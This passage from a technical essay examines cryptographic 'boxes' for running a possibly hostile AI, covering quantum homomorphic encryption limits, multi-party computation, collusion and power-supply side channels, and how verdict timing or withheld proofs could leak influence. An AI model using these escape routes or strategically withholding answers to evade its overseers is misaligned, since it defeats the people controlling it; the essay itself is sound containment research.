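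Andrew Yao's *garbled circuits*, from the 1980s, show that the gap exists. Before putting the program in, the operators choose two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. They also prepare four ciphertexts for each gate. An evaluator with one key for each input wire can decrypt only one of the four, which contains a key for the output wire. It can work through the whole circuit this way without learning which keys stand for 1. If the operators also mask the final output with a pad, the evaluator learns nothing, and only the key holder can read the result.

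The usual version relies on a hardness assumption because it uses a cipher with short keys. One-time pads remove the assumption, but each input key must then mask two output keys, so it must be twice as long as an output key. Key length therefore doubles with every layer of gates. Llama-3-8B has at least 320 successive multiplications, so its input keys would need at least 2³²⁰ bits. Better designs slow this growth for some kinds of circuit, but for circuits in general, the resources required by every known design grow exponentially with depth. A perfectly secret box on one machine is therefore possible for very shallow programs, but nobody has found a practical design for an AI or proved that none exists.

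### The quantum one-time pad

Quantum mechanics allows two parties to agree on a key without any hardness assumption, so researchers have looked for a quantum form of homomorphic encryption with the same advantage. A qubit has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The gate X swaps the two basic states, like NOT, and the gate Z changes the sign of β. To encrypt a qubit with the *quantum one-time pad*, the operators pick two random bits, *x* and *z*, then apply Z if *z* is 1 and X if *x* is 1. Anyone who doesn't know the two bits sees a completely random qubit, whatever its original state.

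Some gates work directly on encrypted qubits. Liang (2014), in *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on universal quantum circuit*, gives the rules for updating the keys afterwards:

| Gate | What the key holder does to the key |
|---|---|
| X, Y or Z | Nothing |
| H | Swaps *x* and *z* |
| P | Replaces *z* with x ⊕ z |
| CNOT, which XORs a control qubit into a target qubit | XORs the control's *x* into the target's *x*, and the target's *z* into the control's *z* |

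Circuits built from these gates are called *Clifford* circuits. Ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently, and on ordinary bits the circuits compute only XORs and NOTs. With only these gates, the quantum pad is no more useful for running a program than the classical one.

One more gate, called T, makes it possible to build any circuit. When the evaluator applies T to an encrypted qubit, the result contains an extra P gate if *x* is 1. Updating the key can't correct this, and the evaluator can't either, because it doesn't know *x*. In Liang's scheme, the evaluator sends the qubit to the key holder, who removes the extra gate if necessary, encrypts the qubit again with two fresh random bits and sends it back. This preserves perfect secrecy but requires one exchange for every T gate.

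Running an AI would take a very large number of exchanges, one for each T gate. A standard construction of AND uses seven T gates, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 500 ANDs. Llama-3-8B performs about 8 billion multiplications for each token, so a single token would require nearly 3 × 10¹³ exchanges. At a million exchanges a second, that would take about eleven months. The machine with the key would also have to stay in contact with the evaluator throughout the run.

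### Limits on quantum schemes

Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014), in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption*, showed that no cleverer scheme can be perfectly secret, always correct, free of interaction and efficient while allowing every computation. If S is the set of operations that the evaluator may choose from, the encrypted result must take up at least

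log₂ |S| qubits.

The proof starts from the fact that, in quantum mechanics, if the evaluator's ciphertext reveals nothing about the data, the key holder's side must still contain all of the data, perhaps in scrambled form. Whatever the evaluator sends back can't depend on the data, so it can only act as instructions for an operation that decryption performs on the key holder's side. An earlier theorem shows that instructions for different operations must be perfectly distinguishable, so there must be room for |S| distinguishable states.

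The reversible functions on *n* bits are the ways of rearranging the 2ⁿ possible strings, and there are (2ⁿ)! of them. A scheme that allows them all needs

log₂((2ⁿ)!) ≈ (n − 1.44) · 2ⁿ

qubits for its result. That is about 8,800 qubits for ten bits of data and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for fifty. Yu and his co-authors concluded that an efficient scheme has to give up perfect secrecy, give up guaranteed correctness or restrict the set of operations.

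Giving up a little secrecy doesn't help. Newman (2018), in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, considered schemes in which the ciphertexts of any two messages are within a distance ε of each other, by the quantum counterpart of statistical distance. He used a theorem by Ashwin Nayak about storing N ordinary bits in *m* qubits so that a reader can recover any one chosen bit with probability at least *p*. Nayak proved that

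m ≥ N(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A homomorphic scheme provides this kind of storage. The N = 2ⁿ bits are the values of some function *f* on every *n*-bit input. Someone encrypts a fixed input and has the evaluator apply *f* to it. To read f(x) later, they adjust the key as if they had encrypted *x* at the start, and then decrypt. This is possible because the ciphertexts of different inputs are almost identical, and it fails with probability at most ε. If the scheme allows every function with a one-bit output, the two sides must therefore exchange at least

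2ⁿ(1 − H(ε)) qubits.

At ε = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 0.92, so the small leak saves only 8 per cent. Newman states the conclusion for every ε below 1, but the formula gives zero at ε = ½, so it is informative only for smaller values. A box would need ε far below ½ anyway.

Newman stresses that neither bound rules out a levelled scheme, which handles circuits only up to a chosen size. Each gate in a million-gate circuit has a type and two inputs from roughly a million wires, so describing the circuit takes at most about 42 million bits, and the bounds can't require more than that. He mentions evidence from Aaronson and colleagues that a natural one-round form of perfectly secret quantum scheme is impossible, but this isn't a proof either.

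Hu, Ouyang and Tomamichel (2022), in *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption*, proved a limit that applies even to schemes that allow only Clifford circuits:

ε_d + ε_c + 4√ε ≥ ½.

Here ε_d measures how much the evaluator can learn about the data, ε_c how much the key holder can learn about the evaluator's circuit beyond what the output reveals, and ε how far the result may be from the correct one. The three can't all be 0.01, because the left side of the inequality would be only 0.42. The proof uses the scheme to build *oblivious transfer*, in which one party learns one of another party's two bits, but not both, without revealing which one. No quantum protocol can fully secure this task.

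The trade-off does no harm for a box. The operators publish the circuit, so they can accept any value of ε_c, however large, and keep the other two at zero.

### What restricted schemes can hide

Several unconditional schemes support a smaller set of operations. Newman describes one by Ouyang, Tan and Fitzsimons. It handles Clifford circuits with a constant number of T gates, and its ciphertexts are exponentially close to each other. The limit on T gates makes the scheme of little use for an AI that needs trillions of them.

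Others weaken the definition of secrecy. In *A quantum approach to homomorphic encryption*, Tan, Kettlewell and colleagues (2015) encode a message in the internal states of identical particles, and the evaluator manipulates only the particles' positions. With *m* particles that each have *d* internal states, the message has m log₂ d bits, and an eavesdropper can learn at most log₂(m!) of them. For example, ten particles with 1,024 states each hold 100 bits, and the eavesdropper can learn at most about 22. That could be useful for protecting data, but the argument for containment needs the ciphertexts of a dangerous program and a harmless one to be nearly indistinguishable, and a single leaked bit could be enough to tell them apart.

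Interactive protocols can do more. In *blind quantum computation*, a client directs a quantum computer over many rounds without revealing her data or the computation. Such protocols can be unconditionally secure, but like Liang's exchanges, they require a trusted device that takes part for the whole run.

### Terrisse's attempt

In December 2023, Terrisse announced in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* that perfectly secret FHE already existed. The scheme, from Liang's *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (2013), uses the quantum one-time pad. He wrote that it needed a quantum computer but no hardness assumption, and that it made a program at most three times slower, because it replaces each CNOT with up to three gates. He planned to implement the scheme and have a computer check the proof.

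These claims can't all hold for a box. If a scheme allows every operation on ten qubits of data, returning only ten qubits is far below the minimum of about 8,800. Liang's scheme avoids the contradiction by giving the evaluator the secret key. He says so in his abstract, and later notes that only the key's owner can process the encrypted qubits correctly. An evaluator with the key could decrypt the boxed program.

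Terrisse found the problem in a different way, reporting in 2024 that anyone who watched the ciphertext change could learn about the program. Suppose a control bit is 1, a target bit is 0, and the key's *x* bits are 01, so the ciphertext is 11. A CNOT turns the message 10 into 11, and because the key stays the same, the new ciphertext is 10. The second bit has changed, which happens only if the control bit is 1. The scheme reuses a one-time pad by encrypting the message before and after the gate with the same key.

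Longer computations leak information in the same way. If a program returns to its starting state after two steps for one input and after three for another, the ciphertext repeats on the same schedule, and an observer can tell which input the program received. She could also see when the AI had stopped, since the ciphertext would stop changing.

Terrisse did not report that Liang had confirmed the flaw, but Liang had already described the limitation behind it. His 2013 proof correctly shows that a single ciphertext looks completely random to someone without the key, but it doesn't cover an observer who sees two in a row. A computer could have checked that proof without finding an error. In the same paper, Liang proved that if the key stays the same and the evaluator's operation doesn't depend on it, the evaluator can only leave the data alone, apart from flips that change only an unobservable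 sign. In 2014 he wrote that the scheme was unsuitable for delegating a computation securely, and Liang and Yang (2015), in *Quantum fully homomorphic encryption scheme based on quantum fault-tolerant construction*, accepted that perfect security would require exponential storage.

Terrisse repaired part of the scheme by changing the key after each gate and making the operation on the ciphertext independent of the key. He found rules for H, P (which he calls S) and CNOT, which together are enough for every Clifford circuit. These rules serve the same purpose as those Liang published in 2014. Terrisse's search program for single-qubit gates found no way to handle T, which he took as proof that it can't be done without extra qubits. The search was infeasible for two-qubit gates because it would have had to cover 2⁶⁴ combinations of key-update functions.

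The repaired scheme doesn't violate the bound of Yu and his co-authors. There are 24 Clifford operations on one qubit, so if the key holder didn't know which one the evaluator had applied, she would need at least 4.6 qubits back. The scheme returns one qubit, which is enough only because she knows the circuit and updates the key to match.

Terrisse also began to doubt whether the project was a good idea. If encryption slowed a program down so little, someone could secretly train a superintelligence on rented computers. He thought the danger came from the speed, not the perfect secrecy, since computational schemes already hide a program well enough from the authorities. He offered to stop if most people thought his research did more harm than good.

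### Later claims of perfect security

Terrisse hoped that another of Liang's schemes, which uses extra qubits for the T gate, would have no flaw. Liang's *Teleportation-based quantum homomorphic encryption scheme with quasi-compactness and perfect security* (2018) describes a scheme of this type. "Quasi-compactness" means that decryption takes longer the more T gates the circuit contains. A key holder would never have to run the AI unencrypted, but every AND needs T gates, so her work would grow with the AI's computation.

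New claims still appear. *Multi-party dynamic quantum homomorphic encryption scheme based on rotation operators* (2025) presents a theorem that its scheme leaks nothing about the data or the key. The proof relies mainly on the data being initially encrypted with a quantum one-time pad, and cites earlier work for the T gates. Nobody disputes the security of the pad. If the rest of the proof is also correct, the scheme must have some other limitation, such as laborious decryption or a restricted set of circuits. Anyone assessing such a scheme for a box can start by checking whether the evaluator needs the key and how the key holder's work grows with the number of T gates.

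Specialists still see the same limits. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) separates quantum schemes that rely on hardness assumptions from unconditional ones, and warns that impossibility results may restrict what the unconditional ones can compute. *Homomorphic Quantum Error Correction* (2026) still treats unconditional security for arbitrary circuits as impossible without exponential resources. The quantum schemes that handle any circuit of reasonable size in one round, with little work for the key holder, use classical FHE as a component, so they depend on the same unproven assumption as the box they would replace.

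## Removing the assumption by splitting the computation

The limits in the previous section apply to a single evaluator. Several machines together can avoid them, just as several servers can avoid the limit on private information retrieval. The operators split the boxed program so that each machine holds only numbers that look random, and the machines run it jointly. This requires no hardness assumption or quantum computer, but the machines can read the program if they combine what they hold.

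### Splitting a number into shares

*Secret sharing* splits a value into pieces, called shares, so that someone with too few shares learns nothing about the value. Adi Shamir's 1979 version hides the value in a polynomial.

Suppose the operators want to share the number 3 among three machines, working modulo 11. They pick a random slope from 0 to 10, say 2, and form the line f(x) = 3 + 2x. Machine 1 receives f(1) = 5, machine 2 receives f(2) = 7 and machine 3 receives f(3) = 9. The secret is f(0), which no machine receives.

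Any two machines can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. Machines 1 and 2, for example, can compute 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. Machine 1 alone has only the number 5, which could come from a secret of 0 with a slope of 5, or a secret of 1 with a slope of 4. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and all slopes are equally likely, so the share provides no information about the secret. The share is the secret plus a random number modulo 11, which is a one-time pad.

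To protect the secret from any *t* machines, the operators use a random polynomial of degree *t*,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜxᵗ.

Any *t* shares fit every possible secret *s* equally well, while *t* + 1 shares determine the polynomial and therefore the secret.

### Adding and multiplying shares

In 1988, two papers independently showed that machines can run any computation on shares like these without a hardness assumption: *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson) and *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård). Joint computation that reveals only the agreed output is called *secure multi-party computation* (MPC). Earlier general methods for MPC assumed that certain problems are hard to solve.

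Suppose the three machines also hold shares of the number 5, which the operators made with the line 5 + 4x.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 + 2x |
| Shares of 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 + 4x |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 + 6x |
| Product of the two shares | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 + 8x² |

To add the secrets, each machine adds its own two shares and sends no messages. The results lie on the line 8 + 6x, so machines 1 and 2 can recover the sum by computing 2 × 3 − 9 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11.

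Multiplying the shares also gives points on a polynomial with the right value at zero. The product of the two lines is 15 + 22x + 8x², or 4 + 8x² modulo 11, and 4 is the remainder when 3 × 5 is divided by 11. This polynomial is a parabola, so it takes three points to determine it. The three machines together can compute 3 × 1 − 3 × 3 + 10 = 4. Machines 1 and 2 alone, using the formula for a line, would get 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, or 10 modulo 11, which is wrong.

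Multiplying two polynomials of degree *t* gives one of degree 2*t*. If the polynomials start as lines, two multiplications in a row would raise the degree to 4, and recovering the answer would take five machines. The machines therefore have to lower the degree after each multiplication.

Ben-Or and colleagues also noticed a subtler problem: the product polynomial always splits into two factors, so it isn't random. Suppose the machines published their products 1, 3 and 10 to read the answer. Everyone should learn only that the two secrets multiply to 4, which leaves ten possible pairs. But machine 1 also knows its own shares, 5 and 9, so by factoring the parabola it could rule out every pair except (3, 5) and (4, 1).

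### Bringing the degree back down

To solve both problems, the machines "share the shares" (Kalai, 2025, *Secure Multi-Party Computation*). Each machine treats its product as a new secret and splits it among all three with a fresh random line.

Suppose machine 1 shares its 1 with the line 1 + 5x, machine 2 shares its 3 with 3 + x, and machine 3 shares its 10 with 10 + 7x. Machine 1 then holds the shares 6, 4 and 6, one from each line, including its own. It applies the formula that recovers the answer from three points and gets 3 × 6 − 3 × 4 + 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Machine 2 does the same with 0, 5 and 2 and gets 9, while machine 3 uses 5, 6 and 9 and gets 6.

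The new shares 1, 9 and 6 lie on the line 4 + 8x, so the machines now hold the product 4 in the form needed for the next multiplication. None of them has learned anything, because every share it received came from a line with a random slope.

The 1988 protocols worked slightly differently. In the version by Ben-Or and colleagues, the machines add random polynomials that equal zero at x = 0, which hides the factors, then apply a fixed formula that removes the highest powers. In the version by Chaum and colleagues, the machines mask the product with a random bit that nobody knows, reveal the masked bit, and use a second, low-degree sharing of the same random bit to cancel the mask.

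The machines can now add and multiply any number of times, which is enough to run any circuit, including the interpreter for a boxed program. At the end, they send the operators their shares of the output, and recovering the output takes the same small amount of work however long the program ran. No perfectly secret scheme on one machine can do this for every function, as the retrieval argument shows.

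### How many machines can fail

MPC researchers distinguish two kinds of bad behaviour. *Semi-honest* machines follow the protocol but pool everything they receive. *Malicious* machines may also send false messages. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that a protocol run on *n* machines can withstand fewer than *n*/2 semi-honest machines or fewer than *n*/3 malicious ones.

| Machines | Semi-honest machines tolerated | Malicious machines tolerated |
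|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

The limit of one half comes from multiplication. Hiding the secret from *t* machines takes a polynomial of degree *t*, and recovering a product of two such polynomials takes 2*t* + 1 points, so there must be at least 2*t* + 1 machines.

The limit of one third comes from having to correct lies. Suppose a fourth machine joins the example and receives the share 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. Machine 3 then claims that its share is 4 instead of 9. The other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so anyone can identify the lie and recover the secret. With only three machines, the shares would be 5, 7 and 4. Each pair of points would lie on a different line, and nobody could tell which pair to trust.

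The boxed program cannot make a machine report a false value, but an intruder or a hardware fault could. If machine 1 changed its share of the secret from 5 to 6, anyone using only the first two shares would compute 2 × 6 − 7 = 5 instead of 3. This is as serious as it was with homomorphic encryption, where an intruder could forge the output gate's verdict.

A box needs less protection than the one-third limit suggests, because it doesn't have to finish the computation. With three machines, the operators would notice that the shares 6, 7 and 9 don't fall on a line. They couldn't tell which share was false, but they could stop the computation. Feng and Yang (2022), in *Concretely efficient secure multi-party computation protocols*, call this *security with abort*, and the protocols they survey provide it as long as fewer than half the machines are malicious. The machines also have to check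 the multiplications, because a false value sent partway through can produce a wrong answer whose shares are consistent.

### Why two machines can't compute AND

A box with only two machines would need less hardware, but two machines that start with nothing in common can't compute AND without a hardness assumption. Ben-Or and colleagues left most of the proof for OR to the reader, but the argument for AND is short.

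Suppose machine 1 has a bit *x* and machine 2 has a bit *y*, and the protocol should let both learn x AND y and nothing else. Each machine computes its messages using only its own bit, its own random numbers and the messages so far. The probability of a conversation *m* is therefore a product A(m, x) · B(m, y), with one factor for each machine.

If *y* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *x* is, so machine 2 must not be able to work out *x*. Every conversation must be equally likely for both values of *x*:

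A(m, 0) · B(m, 0) = A(m, 1) · B(m, 0).

Similarly, if *x* is 0, machine 1 must not be able to work out *y*:

A(m, 0) · B(m, 0) = A(m, 0) · B(m, 1).

If a conversation m can occur when both bits are 0, neither factor is zero, so A(m, 0) = A(m, 1) and B(m, 0) = B(m, 1). The conversation is therefore equally likely for all four combinations of bits. When *x* = 1, Machine 1 receives the same conversations with the same probabilities whether *y* is 0 or 1, so it can't determine which answer is right.

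If two machines could compute AND on shares, each could split its own bit into shares, run the protocol and reveal its share of the answer. They would then have privately computed AND of their two bits, which the argument rules out, so they can't compute AND on shares. The same argument explains why a protocol can withstand collusion only by fewer than half the machines. If six machines could withstand any three colluding, two people could each run three of them and privately compute AND, which is again impossible. For single bits, two machines can privately compute only functions built from XOR and NOT, the same functions that work under a one-time pad.

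The operators can get round this result by giving the machines related random numbers in advance. Feng and Yang describe the usual method, *Beaver triples*. For each multiplication, a trusted dealer picks two random bits *a* and *b*, computes c = ab, and splits all three between the machines using XOR. To multiply the shared bits *x* and *y*, the machines reveal d = x ⊕ a and e = y ⊕ b, which act as one-time-pad ciphertexts. Then

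xy = (d ⊕ a)(e ⊕ b) = de ⊕ db ⊕ ea ⊕ c.

Both machines know *d* and *e*, so each can work out its share of the result alone.

This suits a box quite well, because the operators already need a trusted machine to split the program, and that machine could prepare the triples before the run and then erase its copies. But each triple can be used only once, so at three eight-byte numbers per triple, Llama-3-8B would use about 190 gigabytes of triples on each machine for every token. Triples for whole matrices would reduce this considerably.

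### Terrisse's proposal

After finding the flaw in his quantum scheme, Terrisse proposed in July 2026 to box an AI with multi-party computation (MPC). The operators still turn the AI into data for a public interpreter, but they split the data into shares held by three machines instead of encrypting it. The machines run the interpreter on their shares and return shares of the result to the operators. The protocols are nearly forty years old, so the scheme needs no new cryptography. Terrisse thought AI safety researchers had neglected them.

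He implemented the protocol of Chaum and colleagues in Python. His program replaces arithmetic modulo 11 with a four-element number system in which addition is XOR. Three machines require at least four elements because each machine needs its own point and the point zero is reserved for the secret.

He tested the program on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. Rule 60 replaces each cell in a row with the XOR of itself and its left neighbour. It ran at around 133,000 steps a second on 256 cells, because XOR requires no messages. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it also needs AND, which slowed it to around 4,000 steps a second. In the Game of Life, a large pattern called Breeder 1 took about one second per step, three times as long as without the protocol.

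These results show that the program works and that the arithmetic takes little computation. They don't test whether it confines anything, because all the shares were in one computer's memory, in separate lists. Anything that could read this memory could have recovered the program. The threefold slowdown also excludes the time messages take to travel between machines. It is relative to Terrisse's own unprotected version, and the slowdown might be much larger relative to a highly optimised Game of Life program.

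### What the proof covers

Terrisse applies the argument that secrecy implies containment to all three machines and concludes that the program can't affect any of them. This is correct for each machine separately. The shares and messages that machine 1 receives have the same probability distribution whatever the program is, so the machine's chance of catching fire is the same too.

The argument also covers several machines if they could cause harm only individually, not by acting together. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the probabilities that machines 1, 2 and 3 cause a disaster while running a harmless program. None of these probabilities depends on the program, so the probability that at least one machine causes a disaster while running the dangerous program is at most h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

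But the proof doesn't cover harm that depends on two machines together. Suppose machine 1 holds a random bit *r* and machine 2 holds *r* ⊕ *s*, where *s* is a bit of the program. Each machine's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *s* is, but the two bits are equal if *s* is 0 and differ if *s* is 1. Suppose also that each machine draws more power when its bit is 1, and that they share a power supply that fails when both draw more power at once. The supply fails half the time if *s* is 0 and never if *s* is 1, so the program affects the outside world even though neither machine reveals anything on its own.

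No protocol can prevent this entirely, because the shares together determine the program. With homomorphic encryption, by contrast, the secrecy argument covers everything the evaluator does, including any combined effect of thousands of processors in one building. An MPC box has that protection only within each machine, so anything that touches two machines, such as a power supply, a cooling system or an administrator, needs separate attention.

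Someone could also tap the wires between the machines. In the multiplication example, machine 1 sent 0 to machine 2 and 5 to machine 3. Anyone who tapped both wires could draw the line through these points and find that machine 1's product was 1. Tapping every wire would reveal all three products, and therefore the answer, without access to any of the machines.

The 1988 proofs avoid this by assuming private channels, and Chaum and colleagues warned that their protocols are only as secure as the channels the machines use. They suggested writing messages on paper and handing them over. Kalai says cryptographers freely assume such channels because encryption and digital signatures can provide them. But if the operators use ordinary encryption, an outsider who records all the traffic could later break the cipher and read it, so the box's security would again depend on a hardness assumption.

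A one-time pad would avoid this, and it works here because nobody has to compute on messages in transit. The machines also need to detect forged messages, which they can do without a hardness assumption by attaching short codes computed from further secret random numbers.

### Trusting the machines not to pool their shares

The *non-collusion assumption* says that no more than a set number of machines pool their shares. With three machines and lines, that number is one. If more machines pool their shares, the box offers no further protection. An outsider who steals the shares of two machines needs only to compute 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 and do the same for every other number in the program. She doesn't need a new algorithm, a quantum computer or a superintelligence.

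A box built on FHE has a similar weakness, because anyone who obtains both the key and the ciphertexts can decrypt them. But the evaluator never uses the key, so the operators can keep it in a safe for the whole run, or destroy it beforehand if they don't want an answer. An MPC box has no separate key to store offline, because machine 2's shares act as the key to machine 1's, and both machines must stay on and connected while the program runs.

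An outsider could also copy the machines one at a time. If she took machine 1's shares in January and machine 2's in March, she could recover any part of the program that hadn't changed in between, such as a neural network's weights. The machines can prevent this by regularly adding fresh shares of zero to the shares they hold. Suppose they use the line 0 + 6x, whose shares are 6, 1 and 7. The shares of 3 change from 5, 7 and 9 to 0, 8 and 5, which lie on the line 3 + 8x. If the outsider combined the old 5 with the new 8, she would get 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 instead of 3. The machines have to erase their old shares for this to work.

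MPC has an advantage over FHE once the run is over. If the operators wipe two of the three machines, the shares on the third reveal nothing, and no later discovery in mathematics can change that. The same is true of shares that someone copied from one machine. With FHE, a later discovery could break the encryption and expose the contents of any ciphertext that still exists.

The likelihood of collusion depends mostly on whether the machines can fail for the same reason. Suppose an outsider has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each machine, independently of the others. With three machines, her chance of breaking into at least two is about 1 in 3,400. With seven machines and a threshold of three, she needs four, and the chance falls to about 1 in 3 million. But if all the machines run the same software, a single flaw could expose all of them, and her chance might be close to 1 per cent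 however many there are.

The operators can reduce this risk by choosing machines with different owners, hardware, software and administrators. An inspector can at least partly check this separation, unlike the hardness of LWE. But keeping machines separate is a familiar security problem, and organisations have not been very good at solving it. I expect an outside superintelligence that is good at hacking and persuasion to find it easier to compromise two well-guarded computers than to solve a lattice problem.

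The proofs can also fail to match what the machines do. Terrisse has pointed out that the one-time pad failed in an unexpected way during the Second World War, despite its proof of perfect secrecy. MPC protocols have had similar problems. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces a fast multiplication step in an earlier protocol because that step leaked private data.

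Splitting the program among several owners also has a political advantage. *FHE Can't Save Us* warns that whoever holds the keys to a boxed superintelligence would have dangerous power, and suggests dividing the keys and the computation among representatives of different nations. With MPC, no single owner could open the box, but any group large enough to open it could do so without the others knowing.

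### The cost of distance

The critic estimated that adding MPC to a box that already uses FHE would make it at least 100 times slower still. Terrisse replied that MPC could replace FHE and would be several orders of magnitude faster. Dahl (2017) describes the trade-off more carefully in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*: MPC needs much less computation than homomorphic encryption but much more interaction.

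The interaction takes time because messages can't travel faster than light. Terrisse recommends keeping the machines at least a kilometre apart so that they don't leak shares to one another, and light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre. The machines can handle all the ANDs in one layer of the circuit at once and exchange the necessary random numbers beforehand, so each layer needs only one message delay. A million layers would then take about 3.3 seconds at one kilometre. If the machines were on opposite sides of the Earth, light would need about 0.043 seconds to travel straight through, and a million layers would take about 12 hours. A real cable runs around the surface and carries light at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the total would be closer to 28 hours.

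Terrisse says that MPC slows a program down only by a constant factor, which is true of the number of operations but not of the running time. Each step of Rule 110 needs two ANDs, one after the other. With a delay of 0.043 seconds for each, his test would drop from 4,000 steps a second to about 12. Even with the parties only one kilometre apart, a circuit that would otherwise take a nanosecond per layer would run more than 3,000 times slower.

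Extra machines can reduce the number of exchanges. Ben-Or and colleagues noted that the machines can wait to lower the degree until it is about to exceed what they can recover. Starting from lines, two multiplications in a row give degree 4 and three give degree 8, so five machines could do two layers per exchange and nine could do three. *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction* (Bar-Ilan and Beaver, 1989) made the number of exchanges independent of depth. For general circuits, however, the known unconditional methods that achieve this need messages that grow exponentially with depth, much like garbled circuits built from one-time pads.

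Language models suit MPC better than most programs do, because they perform a huge number of multiplications in relatively few layers. With 320 sequential multiplications per token, message delays would add about one second to a thousand-token answer if the parties were one kilometre apart, and nearly four hours if they were separated by the Earth's diameter. Real protocols need more exchanges, because functions such as exponentials and comparisons take many steps.

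### Language models under MPC

MPC systems often also protect the model's weights, which the FHE systems described earlier left unencrypted. *Comet* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's owner splits the weights among at least two servers that don't collude. A box could use the same arrangement.

When a neuron adds up thousands of products, each server can add its own products first and share only the total, so the servers don't have to exchange a message for every multiplication. Llama-3-8B does about 8 billion multiplications per token, but the servers would share only about 1.5 million numbers, not counting those for the other functions.

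Multiplication requires an extra rounding step. Dahl stores 0.5 as 500,000, so the product of two such numbers is a million times too large. To remove the extra factor, the machines add a large random mask to the product and reveal the sum to one of them. The mask hides the product statistically rather than perfectly, but the security is still unconditional, and the operators can make the leak as small as they like by using a longer mask.

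Published speeds vary widely. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for LLaMA-7B under PUMA, a three-machine system from 2023, and 832.2 seconds under BumbleBee, a two-machine system from the same year. It reports 1.61 seconds per token for its own method, which uses FHE. However, that time is an average over a thousand tokens. It also grows in proportion to the size of the fine-tuning adjustment, which suggests that most of the model isn't encrypted.

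These figures don't support the claim that MPC is orders of magnitude faster than FHE for language models. In 2026, Yu and colleagues estimated that a slightly larger model would take less than 100 seconds per token under FHE. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MPC because PUMA is three years older, ran on ordinary processors and protected the weights.

MPC has also become faster since then. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a system that splits the work between two servers with one GPU each. It ran BERT-large, an older language model, on a 128-token input in 25.7 per cent less time than Sigma, the best earlier system of its type. It also cut communication by about 16 per cent and the size of the keys the servers need beforehand by about 24 per cent.

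More machines make collusion harder but slow the computation. In tests with small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two machines to four raised the time from 72 to 158 milliseconds in one case and from 466 to 1,811 in another, even without network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* reduces the work per machine by hiding several secrets in one polynomial, but this lowers the number of colluding machines the method can withstand. With 63 machines, that number falls from 31 when each polynomial hides one secret to 16 when it hides 16. The tests simulated up to 63 machines on 11 servers from a single cloud provider, which is reasonable for measuring speed, but in a real box the provider could recover everything.

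Most of these systems are only computationally secure. The protocol in *MPCache* (2025), which comes from PUMA, uses three random masks that add up to zero for each multiplication. The machines generate these masks from short seeds with a pseudorandom generator. FuseFSS relies on function secret sharing, whose practical versions also use pseudorandom generators. BumbleBee has two machines and no trusted dealer, so it needs a hardness assumption.

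Three machines could make the masks unconditionally secure by sending one another truly random numbers. Each machine would then send two numbers per multiplication, instead of the one it sends in the pseudorandom version. For larger groups, Feng and Yang report two numbers per machine for the best pseudorandom protocol and four for the best unconditional one. Doubling the traffic adds little overhead compared with FHE.

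The pads for the wires would add to this. At eight bytes each, the 1.5 million shared numbers for one Llama token come to 12 megabytes. If the other functions and the extra masks made that 100 times larger, each wire would use 1.2 gigabytes of random key per token, and a 20-terabyte drive would last for about 17,000 tokens. That would be enough for a long report, but not for months of work by a superintelligence. The operators would also have to deliver identical drives to the two ends of each wire without anyone copying them.

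## Letting an answer out of the box

Encrypting or splitting the boxed program protects the outside world only while its output stays hidden. Once someone reads an answer, it makes no difference whether the box was perfectly secret or relied on LWE. The operators therefore have to decide how much the program may send.

### Four kinds of output

| What the key holder decrypts | What the operators gain | What the program can influence |
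|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, except that running the program is safer than it would be outside the box | Nothing |
| One bit, pass or fail | Whether the program produced something that meets the test | Which of the two verdicts appears |
| The only answer that can pass the test | The answer | Whether the answer appears |
| Free text | Anything the program can express | Everything in the text |

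Even one bit of output can be useful. Suppose the output gate checks a proof of some theorem and reports only whether it passes. If it passes, the operators learn that the theorem is true, whatever the program wanted, because a false statement has no valid proof. They learn much less from a fail, since the program may have found a proof and withheld it. One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* thought that withholding a proof might be the best strategy for a hostile AI, because the operators might try again with a similar design and more resources. To prevent this, the operators would have to decide in advance what to do after a fail.

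They also have to decide in advance when the verdict appears. In a follow-up post from December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano had the gate accept messages for ten minutes and report after exactly ten. If the program could choose which second the verdict came out, its 600 options would let it send more than nine extra bits.

A longer answer gives the program no more influence than a verdict if only one answer can pass the gate. For example, the operators might ask for the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, smaller factor first, each written with 1,024 binary digits. The gate multiplies the factors and tests whether they are prime. Exactly one string passes, so the program can only choose whether to supply it.

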